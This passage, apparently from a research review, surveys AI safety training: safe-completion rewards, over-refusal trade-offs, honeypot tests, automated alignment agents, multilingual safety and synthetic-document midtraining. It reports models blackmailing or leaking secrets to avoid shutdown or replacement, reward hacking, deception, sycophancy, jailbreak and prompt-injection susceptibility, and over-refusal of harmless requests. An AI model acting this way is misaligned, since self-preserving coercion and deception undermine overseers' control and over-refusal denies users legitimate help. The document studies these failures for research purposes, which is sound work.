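| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 96.1% | 95.5% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 95.8% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 98.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 97.0% | 97.8% |

The trade-off between safety and helpfulness remains. GPT-5.4 Thinking was safer than its predecessor on dual-use prompts but refused 30% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol refused almost none of these but was less safe on dual-use prompts. Astra improved on GPT-5.5 Thinking on all three measures but refused slightly more harmless prompts than GPT-5.6 Sol.

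SecureBio, an outside organization that assesses the biological risks of AI models, found the same pattern when it tested Astra with safeguards in place. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it allowed fewer of the harmless requests (95.3%, compared with 99%).

### Can a grader tell how much detail is dangerous?

Safe-completion training shifts the hardest judgement from the prompt to the answer. To score an answer about biology, the safety reward model has to identify which details would materially help an attacker. Tan and colleagues found that models need knowledge, not just more refusals, to recognise harmful facts, and the same is presumably true of graders. If the reward model misses one type of dangerous detail, the assistant can raise its helpfulness score by supplying it without lowering its safety score.

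The 2025 results might not reveal such a blind spot. The automated safety grader used the same OpenAI policy as the training, so it could have the same gaps. The human reviewers worked independently of the policy, but OpenAI chose them for their record on general knowledge work, not for expertise in fields such as virology.

A good average can also hide a failure on one type of request. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of the model that, without its external biology filters, rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused them all. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused these requests throughout. The cause is unclear, so the failure is not direct evidence against the safe-completion reward, but it shows the value of testing narrow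 categories separately.

Safe-completion training, which teaches a model to judge its own answers, may not remove the need for adversarial examples. Such a model should be hard to fool with a disguised request, because the disguise doesn't make the answer any less dangerous. But on a fixed set of adversarial prompts about high-risk biology, GPT-5.6 Sol refused to give unsafe help only 5.8% of the time, compared with 97.3% for Astra, which had further training on adversarial prompts. OpenAI designed the set to defeat its earlier models, so the 5.8% figure is a poor guide to ordinary use. The comparison is evidence about safe-completion training only if GPT-5.6 Sol had it, as the original GPT-5 models did.

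### Harmless answers that add up

The reward models score one response at a time, so the reward doesn't account for what several answers provide together. Suppose a harmful project requires ten pieces of information, and a user asks about each in a separate conversation. Every answer might deserve a safety score close to 1, even though together they would give the user all ten pieces.

OpenAI recognises this risk. Its analysis of cyber threats notes that a user can combine permissible steps from different sessions, accounts and products into a harmful whole. For biology, the company expects that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help with problems along the way. It therefore adds safeguards outside the model:

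- Monitors block some dual-use help that the model itself would give, such as troubleshooting certain virus experiments. In tests of the GPT-5.6 system, OpenAI's monitors caught 94.8% of high-risk biology examples and 80.6% of cybersecurity ones.
- Reviews of individual accounts look for repeated attempts and requests that escalate towards harm.
- Accounts that seem risky get a version of Astra's behaviour that refuses most dual-use cybersecurity requests.

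OpenAI also tests Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which the danger usually isn't clear from any single message, and reports significant gains over earlier models. Yuan and colleagues graded only the last response in each conversation, so their comparison doesn't show whether a series of safe completions reveals more information than a series of refusals would.

But some people legitimately need the details. Security researchers, for example, may have to build a working attack to prove that a flaw is real. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks under its standard safeguards and 92% with the settings for vetted defenders. The right amount of detail therefore depends on who is asking, which a reward model can't reliably infer from a prompt and a response.

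### Rewarding harmful reasoning and safe answers

Safe-completion training widens the range of answers a model can give. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, try instead to improve the reasoning that comes before the answer. They gave four open reasoning models 1,000 harmful prompts and found that the models rarely explored a harmful interpretation. When a model did, its final answer tended to be harmful too. Kim and Kumar argue that a model that can't explore a harmful idea and then reject it will refuse ambiguous requests as a precaution.

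Their method gives a model two opposing rewards on harmful prompts, one for its reasoning z and one for its answer y:

- reasoning reward = min(M(z), 0.3)
- answer reward = 1 − M(y)

M is the highest harm score that a moderation model gives the text in any category. The cap of 0.3 removes the incentive to make the reasoning extremely harmful. Half of the training prompts are harmless, and on those the model is rewarded for being helpful and not refusing.

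Adding the two rewards together for the whole response did not work well. The model soon learned to give safe answers, but its reasoning kept getting more harmful, even on harmless prompts, where its answers became less helpful. Kim and Kumar then skipped responses whose answers were already fully safe, but this made the reasoning less harmful, the opposite of what they wanted. Training became stable when they applied each reward only to its own part of the response. The resulting model, SEAR-1.5B, has 1.5 billion parameters.

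They summarised safety and compliance in one score:

score = √((D² + C²) ÷ 2)

D is the share of adversarial attacks that the model withstands, and C is the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts that it answers.

| Model | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Reward for a safe answer only | 0.892 |
| Both rewards applied to the whole response | 0.910 |
| Each reward applied to its own part (SEAR-1.5B) | 0.930 |
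| TARS-7B, a larger model from earlier work | 0.909 |

This formula penalizes unbalanced models only lightly. A model that refused everything would score 0.707. A score of 0.930 could mean 93% on both measures, or 100% on safety and only 85% on compliance. The paper plots the two measures without printing their values, so the combined scores alone don't show how much over-refusal fell.

Kim and Kumar also tried to teach the same behaviour by supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For the same prompts, an uncensored model wrote the harmful start of the reasoning, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the shift away from it and the safe answer. This model had a worse balance of safety and compliance than SEAR-1.5B and was less robust to adversarial prompts. Part of the difference may be due to the source of the text, because the SFT examples came from other models, while SEAR-1.5B learned from its own responses.

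SEAR-1.5B did recover better from harmful reasoning. When the researchers forced the reasoning to begin with harmful text, SEAR-1.5B's answers scored 0.901 for safety on one set of prompts, compared with 0.869 for the model rewarded only for safe answers and 0.610 for Qwen3-1.7B.

Unlike OpenAI's reward, the answer reward on harmful prompts ignores helpfulness, so a bare refusal earns full credit. The reasoning can also be harmful. In one published example, SEAR-1.5B works through the steps of a crime before refusing to help, so a user who could read the reasoning would learn much of what the refusal was meant to withhold.

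## Must safety data resemble the situations the model will face?

No dataset can cover every situation in which a model could misbehave, so the value of safety data depends on generalisation, meaning how the trained model behaves in cases the data leaves out. The examples don't have to resemble those cases. In Anthropic's experiments, training on conversations in which Claude advised people about their dilemmas improved its own conduct as an autonomous agent. But generalisation is uneven, and a good score on a test that resembles the training data is weak evidence that the model will behave well in other situations.

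### Honeypots against advice

Kutasov and colleagues cut Claude Sonnet 4's misbehaviour rate in honeypot tests to about 1% by training it on either about 85 million tokens of honeypot scenarios or 3 million tokens of difficult advice. The model itself faces the dilemma and can act on it in the honeypot data, as in the tests, whereas in the advice data a user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice.

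The researchers then ran an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which tests for a wider range of misconduct. The model trained on advice scored best overall, ahead of the models trained on 30 million and 85 million tokens of honeypots. Training on honeypots had suppressed the behaviour tested earlier but did not reduce misconduct on this broader assessment.

A published excerpt shows how the advice carried over. The model learns that an executive who is having an affair plans to shut it down. It considers five options, including blackmail and telling the company's leadership about the affair. It then accepts the shutdown because the decision came through a legitimate process and disagreeing with it doesn't justify resisting unethically. Before this training, models that chose blackmail often called it an ethical grey area and went ahead because the stakes were high.

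Only the advice answers went through the final rewrite, which produced most of their benefit, so the comparison doesn't show that training data works better because it differs from the test. Well-reasoned answers to situations unlike the test can evidently help as much as a far larger set of answers to situations that resemble it, but nobody has reported how a model trained on rewritten honeypot answers would do on the broader audit.

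### Why training close to a test makes it less informative

Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on synthetic honeypots. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, and Claude Opus 4.5, which did not train on honeypots, scored 0% on the same tests. But in situations far from its training data, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models, a difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 that the test scores alone would not have shown.

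Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose 1% of the situations a model meets resemble the honeypots, and the model misbehaves in 22% of those and 2% of all others. Its overall rate is:

0.01 × 22% + 0.99 × 2% = 2.2%

If training lowers the 22% to 1% and changes nothing else, the test score improves by 95%, but the overall rate falls only to about 2.0%. The test might have been a rough guide to the model's behavior elsewhere before the training, but afterwards it mostly measures whether the model learned the examples.

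Kutasov and colleagues now value the honeypot tests partly because they don't train on them. They also chose models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the scenario could not have been in the pretraining data. Even held out, the tests cover only three kinds of misconduct.

### Why chat data left gaps in agentic work

The Anthropic team considered three explanations for the blackmail by Claude 4 models. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, training for other skills might have produced it as a side effect, or the safety data might not have covered such situations, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. The team now thinks this gap in the safety data was largely responsible. The vast majority of the data meant to make Claude 4 helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary chat, with no examples of a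 model using tools as an agent. That had been enough when people mostly used the models for conversation.

Several results support this account. Better safety data reduced misbehaviour without changes to the rest of the training, and so did documents that changed what the model expects of AI characters. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if part of its safety training applied only to the character it had been trained to play. Misbehaviour also fell during RL, when it should have risen if RL were the cause. This is the weakest evidence, because the experiment used only environments that target harmlessness and so can't rule out a contribution from training on coding or other tasks.

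Other developers' models also comply with harmful requests when they have tools. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 on harmful requests after giving them a tool. Depending on the model, 21.3% to 44.1% of these requests led to a tool call, and a judge rated 36.5% to 77.9% of the responses that followed as harmful. These rates don't show how much the tool itself contributed.

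### Tools that the model never uses

A developer could build realistic agentic environments to fill any gap left by chat data, but those are expensive. Kutasov and colleagues tried a much cheaper method. They started with RL environments on many topics. Most contained a harmful request or a jailbreak attempt (an attempt to get round the model's refusals) and had little or no system prompt. They left the user's message unchanged, added tool definitions, and wrote longer, more varied system prompts. Some of these prompts described a setting in which helping with the harmful request might seem acceptable.

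The new environments were still quite unlike the honeypots, because the tools were never useful for the request and a human user was always present. Yet adding them to training made honeypot scores improve faster. The post's introduction says the change "substantially reduced" misbehaviour, while its results section describes the improvement as small but significant.

A likely reason is that the original environments had no tools, so a model could earn the same reward whether it learned to refuse harmful requests in general or only in plain chat. Adding tools to some environments removes that ambiguity. However, the experiment also made the system prompts harder at the same time, which may explain much of the improvement.

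### When direct training is enough

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic consider it sensible to train directly on a problem when it is narrow, such as susceptibility to one known jailbreak, because fixing the symptom then fixes most of the problem. But they regard blackmail as a sign of a broader failure, which training on more examples of declining to blackmail would hide.

Developers can automate such narrow repairs. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presented an agent that fine-tunes a model to fix a given fault with little human help. The agent reduced failures involving sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), political bias and one type of jailbreak, and did better than methods that don't adapt to the results. It is harder to tell whether such repairs also work on tests that the agent never optimised for.

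### Automated researchers and held-out tests

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) examines this question for ten alignment failures. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and data, and tested them on a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method ran for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and the agents searched for up to 48 hours per failure. They were not allowed to use test data or answers from a stronger model, and a monitor read their code to enforce this.

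The agents knew which three to five public benchmarks they had to improve but never saw the test questions. On each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a method covered:

gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of the results (the nth root of the product of n values), so an agent had to improve every benchmark to do well. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%. A method that made no improvement on one of the benchmarks would score zero.

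| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed | What the held-out test changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Pursues a score instead of what the user wants | 96% | Choices in text adventure games |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false under pressure | 82% | New incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data it processes | 79% | An agent with tools |
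| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% | An unseen family of disguises |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes | 60% | Scenes with two people, new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or misuses personal information | 57% | A regulation left out of the search |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% | Unseen games |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% | Checking summaries |
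| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | False premises over several turns |

For all ten failures, the method that scored best in the search also beat the untrained model on the held-out test. The selected methods also produced gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In almost every case, they also did better in Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents scenarios to provoke misconduct in another. The Petri results are stronger evidence because the researchers had used the held-out scores to choose which methods to audit.

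Searching against several benchmarks at once seems to have been essential. When one team of agents optimised a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap there. On the two prompt-injection benchmarks it had not seen, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. Three other teams each worked on one jailbreak benchmark. All three improved their score on it, but the winning models' average change on the other measures was within 3 percentage points of zero, so a single test apparently cannot represent even a fault as narrow as jailbreaks.

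Moving from a middling method to the top one on the leaderboard may also add little real safety. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer. For prompt injection, one of the worst methods scored 7.8, a middling one 2.5 and the top one 2.1. For deception, the top method scored slightly worse than the middling one, at 5.7 against 5.4. The team audited only four methods for each of these failures, so this evidence is tentative.

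Scores for following precise instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, so the claim that the methods preserved general ability needs a caveat. The check for general ability rejected a method only if the drop was statistically significant, which at this sample size required a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points.

### What data did the agents use?

The winning method for reducing deception shows how little the training data has to resemble the tests. The target model, Gemma 2 2B, could state a fact correctly when asked plainly but would contradict it under pressure. The agent collected the model's own answers to plain questions, then trained it to give the same answers when the prompt offered a tip for a pleasing reply or contained a false statement. If a prompt contained the claim that the capital of Australia is Sydney, the training answer corrected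 it, but if an otherwise identical prompt named Canberra, the answer continued without a correction.

The two prompts differ only in whether the statement is true, so the model can't succeed by contradicting every statement. Other examples taught it to keep following harmless formatting instructions, because a model that learns to ignore pressure may also learn to ignore any added text. The set had about 2,000 to 2,600 examples, built from general questions and short lists of facts such as capitals and currencies.

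Most of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed used similar ingredients. About 94% filled in templates, 88% drew on public datasets and 74% used the target model's own outputs. More than half included matched pairs. The median training set ranged from about 300 examples for social bias to 2,800 for hallucination. For seven of the ten failures, better methods did not use noticeably more data than worse ones, though the methods also differed in other ways.

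The training objective can matter more than the data. When the agents could use only supervised fine-tuning to reduce sycophancy, they closed at most 4.5% of the gap with data they designed and 6.0% with unaltered public data. Letting them also train the model towards the token probabilities of a reference copy raised this to 18.7%, and lifting all the restrictions raised it to 26.4%. These results cover one type of failure, with one search per condition.

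In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 chose data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. But Sonnet 5 had optimised for that audit, so the comparison has the same weakness as a honeypot score after honeypot training.

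### The comparison with 28 researchers

The team also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures. Each had published on at least one of the ten failures and could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap on average across several searches, while the human ideas averaged 20%.

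The people could not test and improve their proposals, whereas the agents tried about 150 methods per failure and reported the best. Reporting only the highest score tends to overstate how good a method is. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied randomly with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest would be about 8 points above the average. That is too little to explain the result for deception, but the contest still compares a long search with a single attempt. Chen and colleagues see the contest as a reason for agents to find promising methods and people to refine them. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference in 30 runs.

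Over-refusal limited how much the agents could improve safety. In two larger searches, they tried to reduce ten kinds of misconduct at once in open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. The researchers rejected any model that refused more harmless requests than before. Over-refusal was a factor in 69 of 73 rejections for the smaller model and 84 of 90 for the larger. The best accepted version of the smaller model scored 21.6 on the combined safety measure, while a rejected one scored 48.0. Improving one kind of safety often made the models less helpful but rarely made them less safe in other ways.

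### Leaving out a category of harm

The most direct way to test whether safety training generalises across harms would be to train a model on every category but one, then measure refusals and over-refusal in the missing category. López-Ávila and colleagues ran a more extreme test, training Qwen3-8B to refuse only political manipulation. Unsafe answers on three general safety tests almost disappeared, but the model also refused 74% of the harmless prompts in XSTest.

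Lee and colleagues tested guided self-generation with the same model, three safety tests and safety classifier as the politics-only study. Their data covered many kinds of harm and included harmless prompts. Unsafe answers fell to 5.6%, with only 1.2% over-refusal. The model trained on politics alone had lower harm scores, but largely because it refused so much. The harmless data probably accounts for much of the difference in over-refusal, though the two studies may have used different subsets of the test prompts.

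*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) offers some evidence that models produce different types of harmful answers through a shared mechanism. The researchers chose which weights to remove using harmful examples from one category, excluding any that also belonged to a second category, and then tested the altered model on the second. A shared mechanism would explain why refusal training on one subject spreads to others, though removing weights differs from adding training data.

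Protection against harmful training data can also extend to categories of harm missing from the data used to build it. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) uses reference models to select which tokens in a customer's dataset a model learns from. In one experiment, the researchers left privacy violations out of the harmful data used to build a reference model, then added harmful privacy examples to the customer's dataset. The fine-tuned model stayed much safer than one trained on every token. The reference models generalised to a new category of harmful text, which is different from an assistant learning when to refuse.

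Safety training probably transfers better for some harms than for others. Users who say they want to hurt someone may sound much the same whatever method they have in mind, but Tan and colleagues found that recognising harmful facts takes knowledge of the subject.

### Leaving out a language

Most safety training is in English, and Neuwinger and colleagues found that a model's results in English don't predict how it behaves in other languages. They tested models on 200 harmful requests in the original English, in translation, and in localised versions that replaced some details with people, groups or events from the local culture. The table gives attack success rates, with the last two columns averaged across languages.

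| Model | Original English | Translated | Localised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 11.9% |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Translation made Olmo much less safe, but Llama was most vulnerable in English.

Training in many languages narrowed the gap for the models where it was widest, and it helped almost as much in languages absent from the training data as in those included. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports similar transfer with far fewer languages. Its training set included only four of the ten test languages, yet its method also protected the model in low-resource languages (those with little text available for training), such as Swahili and Javanese. Rival methods tended to help mainly in widely used languages or those they had trained on. According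 to the review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a model trained on 386,000 examples in nine languages also worked in unseen languages and beat models trained on translated English data.

In Neuwinger and colleagues' experiments, supervised fine-tuning followed by preference training cut the multilingual attack success rate for Llama 3.1 8B from 15.9% to 2.0%, but the model's score on school maths problems fell from 84.0% to 68.5%. The researchers suspect that the general data in the mix partly caused the drop in maths.

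Differences inside the model may explain why transfer is uneven. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) traced the internal pathways that a model relies on for safe behaviour in each language. The model was safer in languages that shared more of these pathways with high-resource languages, and blocking the shared pathways reduced safety more in those languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found only weak links between a model's representations of harmful prompts in low-resource languages and those it uses for safety in English. That evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show that the weak links cause harmful answers.

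Translating English prompts is a start, but it misses harms specific to a culture. When Neuwinger and colleagues kept the wording fixed and changed only whether the details were generic or local, the two versions got harmful answers about equally often, but not on the same requests. Of the requests that got a harmful answer in at least one version, only 40% to 45% got one in both. A developer who tested only the translated prompts would have missed many of the failures that the local details exposed.

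## What do documents about good behaviour add to example conversations?

Generated documents about good behaviour can change what a model learns from example conversations and how it acts in situations those conversations don't cover. In the most favourable experiments, adding them cut serious misconduct by more than two thirds. Other developers found little effect on realistic tests, and in some experiments a small amount of later training removed most of the benefit.

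This method, synthetic document training, usually comes before a model learns to hold a conversation.

### What a model falls back on

Kutasov and colleagues suspect that where safety training gives no guidance, a model falls back on what it learned about AI in pretraining. On this account, a model in a honeypot test treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it like the science fiction it was trained on, much of which features an AI that turns on its makers.

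*Alignment Pretraining*, a study from January 2026, calls this starting point the alignment prior, meaning the range of good and bad behaviour that a model predicts for an AI assistant before anyone trains it to be one. If the hypothesis is right, changing only the documents, and not the fine-tuning, should change the model's behaviour.

### Rewriting the harmful parts of the web

In *Safety Pretraining* (April 2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues changed what a model reads about harm in general, not about AI. They scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite harmful ones to add context and explain the dangers. For example, a page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. They prompted the model for varied formats, from podcasts to classroom lectures, and produced 100 billion tokens of rewritten text.

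For pages with scores of 4 or 5, the team also generated dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. It then turned these dialogues into educational articles about the ethics involved.

The researchers pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of the data and gave them all the same instruction tuning, which included safety examples. After this tuning, the standard and safety-pretrained models both had an attack success rate (ASR) below 2%. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school maths problems, which tends to weaken refusals, and measured ASR again. Each of the last three rows adds to the row above it.

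| Pretraining data | ASR after maths fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten harmful pages | 33.6% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| Plus educational articles | 23.0% |

Removing harmful pages without replacing them made the model less safe, perhaps because it had never seen what it was supposed to avoid. Maini and colleagues credit the educational articles with the largest gain, but in their own chart the articles add the smallest, about 2 points. The paper's headline figure of 8.4% also depends on two techniques besides the new text. The team inserted a warning marker into harmful passages during pretraining, and when the finished model writes, a search procedure drops continuations likely to lead to that marker.

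### Changing what a model reads about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* tests the fallback hypothesis more directly. The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens, and varied only the text about AI. Two of the models got extra synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions. The AI acts well in one set of documents and badly in the other, and both sets explain its choice.

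The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with one good and one bad action. The bad action would typically help an AI preserve itself, gain resources or avoid being shut down. The researchers generated documents to match 2,671 of these scenarios and none for the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any post-training.

| Text about AI in the training data | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
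|---|---|---|
| Whatever the web contains | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding examples of good AI behaviour worked much better than removing examples of bad behaviour, so developers don't have to search the entire corpus for stories about misbehaving AI. The effect of adding them also lasted through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference training on the Olmo 3 data. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model that had read about well-behaved AI chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text.

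The documents can be added late in base training. A model trained on 500 million tokens of them in the last 1% of base training made bad choices 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% for a model trained on eleven times as many throughout. Average scores on seven general tests fell by 2 to 4 points in the models trained on documents about well-behaved AI.

These results probably overstate what the documents would do in practice. The researchers generated about 2,800 documents for each matched scenario, and the unmatched scenarios came from the same question-writing model in the same two-option format. Picking the better of two written options is also much easier than behaving well through a long task, which models of this size can't carry out.

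Contrary to the hypothesis, the model that had read about badly behaved AI also made fewer bad choices after post-training than the one trained on ordinary web text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in later training.

### Turning a model spec into documents

The documents in that study show AI systems behaving well in general. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) instead uses generated documents about a particular model spec, a developer's equivalent of Claude's constitution. These documents explain the spec's principles, and example conversations then teach the model to act on them.

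Anthropic's branching method is one way to generate such a collection. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, used a fixed grid for an invented spec, a charter that tells AI dispatchers how to assign crews to trading voyages:

1. They divided the charter into 12 topics and wrote each one up in two versions, one asking for a worked case and the other for a general description.
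2. They combined 36 settings, such as incident investigation, with 68 types of document, such as logbooks and job descriptions. This gave 2,448 combinations.
3. A planning model chose a title, an audience and a summary for each document without seeing the full charter, so that the rules couldn't influence the choice of subjects.
4. Another model wrote the document with the charter and one assigned topic in its prompt, then criticised its draft and rewrote it.
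5. A model judge checked that the document stated the rules correctly, covered its topic and introduced no rules of its own. Automatic checks removed near-duplicates and passages copied from the charter.

About four in five documents from the main batches passed. Google DeepMind recommends deciding, before writing each document, which trait it should show, how the trait will appear in the AI's actions, and how the reader will learn the reason for those actions.

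### How the same examples can teach different values

Li and colleagues illustrate the purpose of the documents with an experiment about cheese. They wrote two specs that recommend the same preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, for different reasons. One spec favours affordable things, and the other favours things associated with America. They trained two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model, each on documents about a different spec, then fine-tuned both on the same conversations about cheese.

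The two models generalised differently from those conversations. The model trained on documents about affordability preferred cheaper items on subjects such as art, transport and fashion. The other model took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Training on the documents without the cheese conversations had a weaker effect.

An idealised calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model is weighing two explanations, A and B, for the examples it sees:

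odds of A over B after training = odds before × (probability of the examples under A ÷ probability under B)

The cheese conversations are equally likely under both explanations, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. If the documents have made affordability nine times as likely as patriotism, it stays nine times as likely after fine-tuning. Neural networks don't follow Bayes' rule exactly, but the rule explains why documents should matter most when the examples are ambiguous.

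There is a simpler possible explanation. Documents that praise American products might make a model more pro-American whatever conversations follow. To separate the two effects, Baines and colleagues calculated:

interaction = (documents and cheese − cheese only) − (documents only − neither)

Each term is the strength of the value in a model with that training. A positive result means that the documents changed what the model learned from the cheese conversations, beyond any effect the documents had alone. The team repeated the experiment with both values on each of six models. Of the 12 results, six were clearly positive, one was barely positive, and five were indistinguishable from zero. In the Llama model, the interaction was strong for America and absent for affordability. Although the team had to reconstruct some of the data and trained each version only once, a dependable effect should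 have appeared more often.

### Documents and conversations on two Qwen models

Li and colleagues also tested whether the method prevents serious misconduct. They wrote a spec about self-preservation that explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained models on 41 million tokens of documents about this spec, then on single-turn conversations that follow it. In the test, a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and could prevent this by, for example, leaking secrets or endangering an employee.

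| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor conversations | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

For Qwen2.5, training on both documents and conversations had a much larger effect than training on either alone. For Qwen3, the conversations accounted for most of the effect. Baines and colleagues tested the released models themselves and measured 3% for Qwen2.5 and 11% for Qwen3 after both kinds of training, which supports the main finding.

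The documents also reduced the number of conversations needed. Training on conversations alone took about 40 times as many to match the combined method on Qwen2.5, and 10 to 60 times as many on Qwen3, depending on whether the conversations included reasoning. But with up to 80,000 conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3's misconduct fell to nearly zero with or without the documents. A developer with plenty of good conversations may gain little from adding documents, at least on this test. The documents were also closer to the test than the conversations were, because the spec deals directly with a model's reaction to being replaced.

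The content of the spec made a difference too. Li and colleagues compared a bare list of five rules with two longer versions, one that explained the reasons for each rule and one that added detailed subrules. Both longer versions reduced misconduct. With the bare list, Qwen2.5 reinterpreted its own rules to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases. Explanations cut this to 2% and subrules to 12%.

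### Anthropic's constitution and stories

Kutasov and colleagues first had a pretrained model write 14 million tokens of stories about AI systems that live up to Claude's constitution. The stories did not target blackmail or any other honeypot scenario. The researchers trained a base model on the stories and then on ordinary chat transcripts. The resulting model misbehaved significantly less than one trained on the transcripts alone, as the fallback hypothesis predicts.

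They then combined documents about the constitution with about 12,000 further stories. Many of these narrate an AI's inner life during ordinary difficult conversations, such as when it sets boundaries or deals with self-criticism. Adding the stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and other misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. With a large collection that emphasised such stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The researchers don't know whether the psychological themes matter or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would work as well.

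Larger collections of documents helped more, and the blackmail rate was still falling at 350 million tokens. The smaller collections weren't random samples of the larger ones, so differences in content may explain some of the trend. The most effective documents either imitated ordinary web text or discussed the constitution openly, as a student might write about a country's constitution. Documents that simply described Claude as an AI that follows the constitution worked less well.

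To test whether the format mattered, the team had Claude turn each document into a conversation in which the assistant gives the same information in reply to a user's question. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and invented less about it than models trained on the conversations. On open-ended questions about values, the documents had only a slight advantage. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models are used to learning facts from documents, whereas a conversation full of unfamiliar claims may also teach a model that the assistant makes things up.

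Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, which suggests they had learned more than its wording. However, they answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. This gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5, so a model may learn a great deal about its intended character without fully identifying with it.

Finally, the team tested whether the improvement would survive reinforcement learning (RL). It took four versions of a small Claude model, three of them trained on constitutional documents, and trained them all in RL environments that reward harmless behaviour. The three document-trained versions kept their lead on the constitution tests and on a light version of Anthropic's alignment audit. This was a favourable test, because the RL encouraged the same behaviour as the documents. The researchers don't expect their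 methods to prevent a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

### OpenAI's negative result

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a less favourable test. The researchers started with three copies of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) from *Alignment Pretraining* about well-behaved AI, another on as many from the same source about badly behaved AI, and the third on neither. All three then received the same reasoning training, with SFT and RL on maths, coding and question answering. The researchers left out safety training so that it would not obscure the documents' effect.

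On the two-option questions from the original study, the models came out in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller and all three scored much higher. On more realistic tests, the pattern mostly disappeared:

- **Chat.** The researchers ran seven tests, including one built from real ChatGPT conversations that tend to draw out deception. On five of them, the good and bad documents led to similar scores. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model that had read about badly behaved AI did better.
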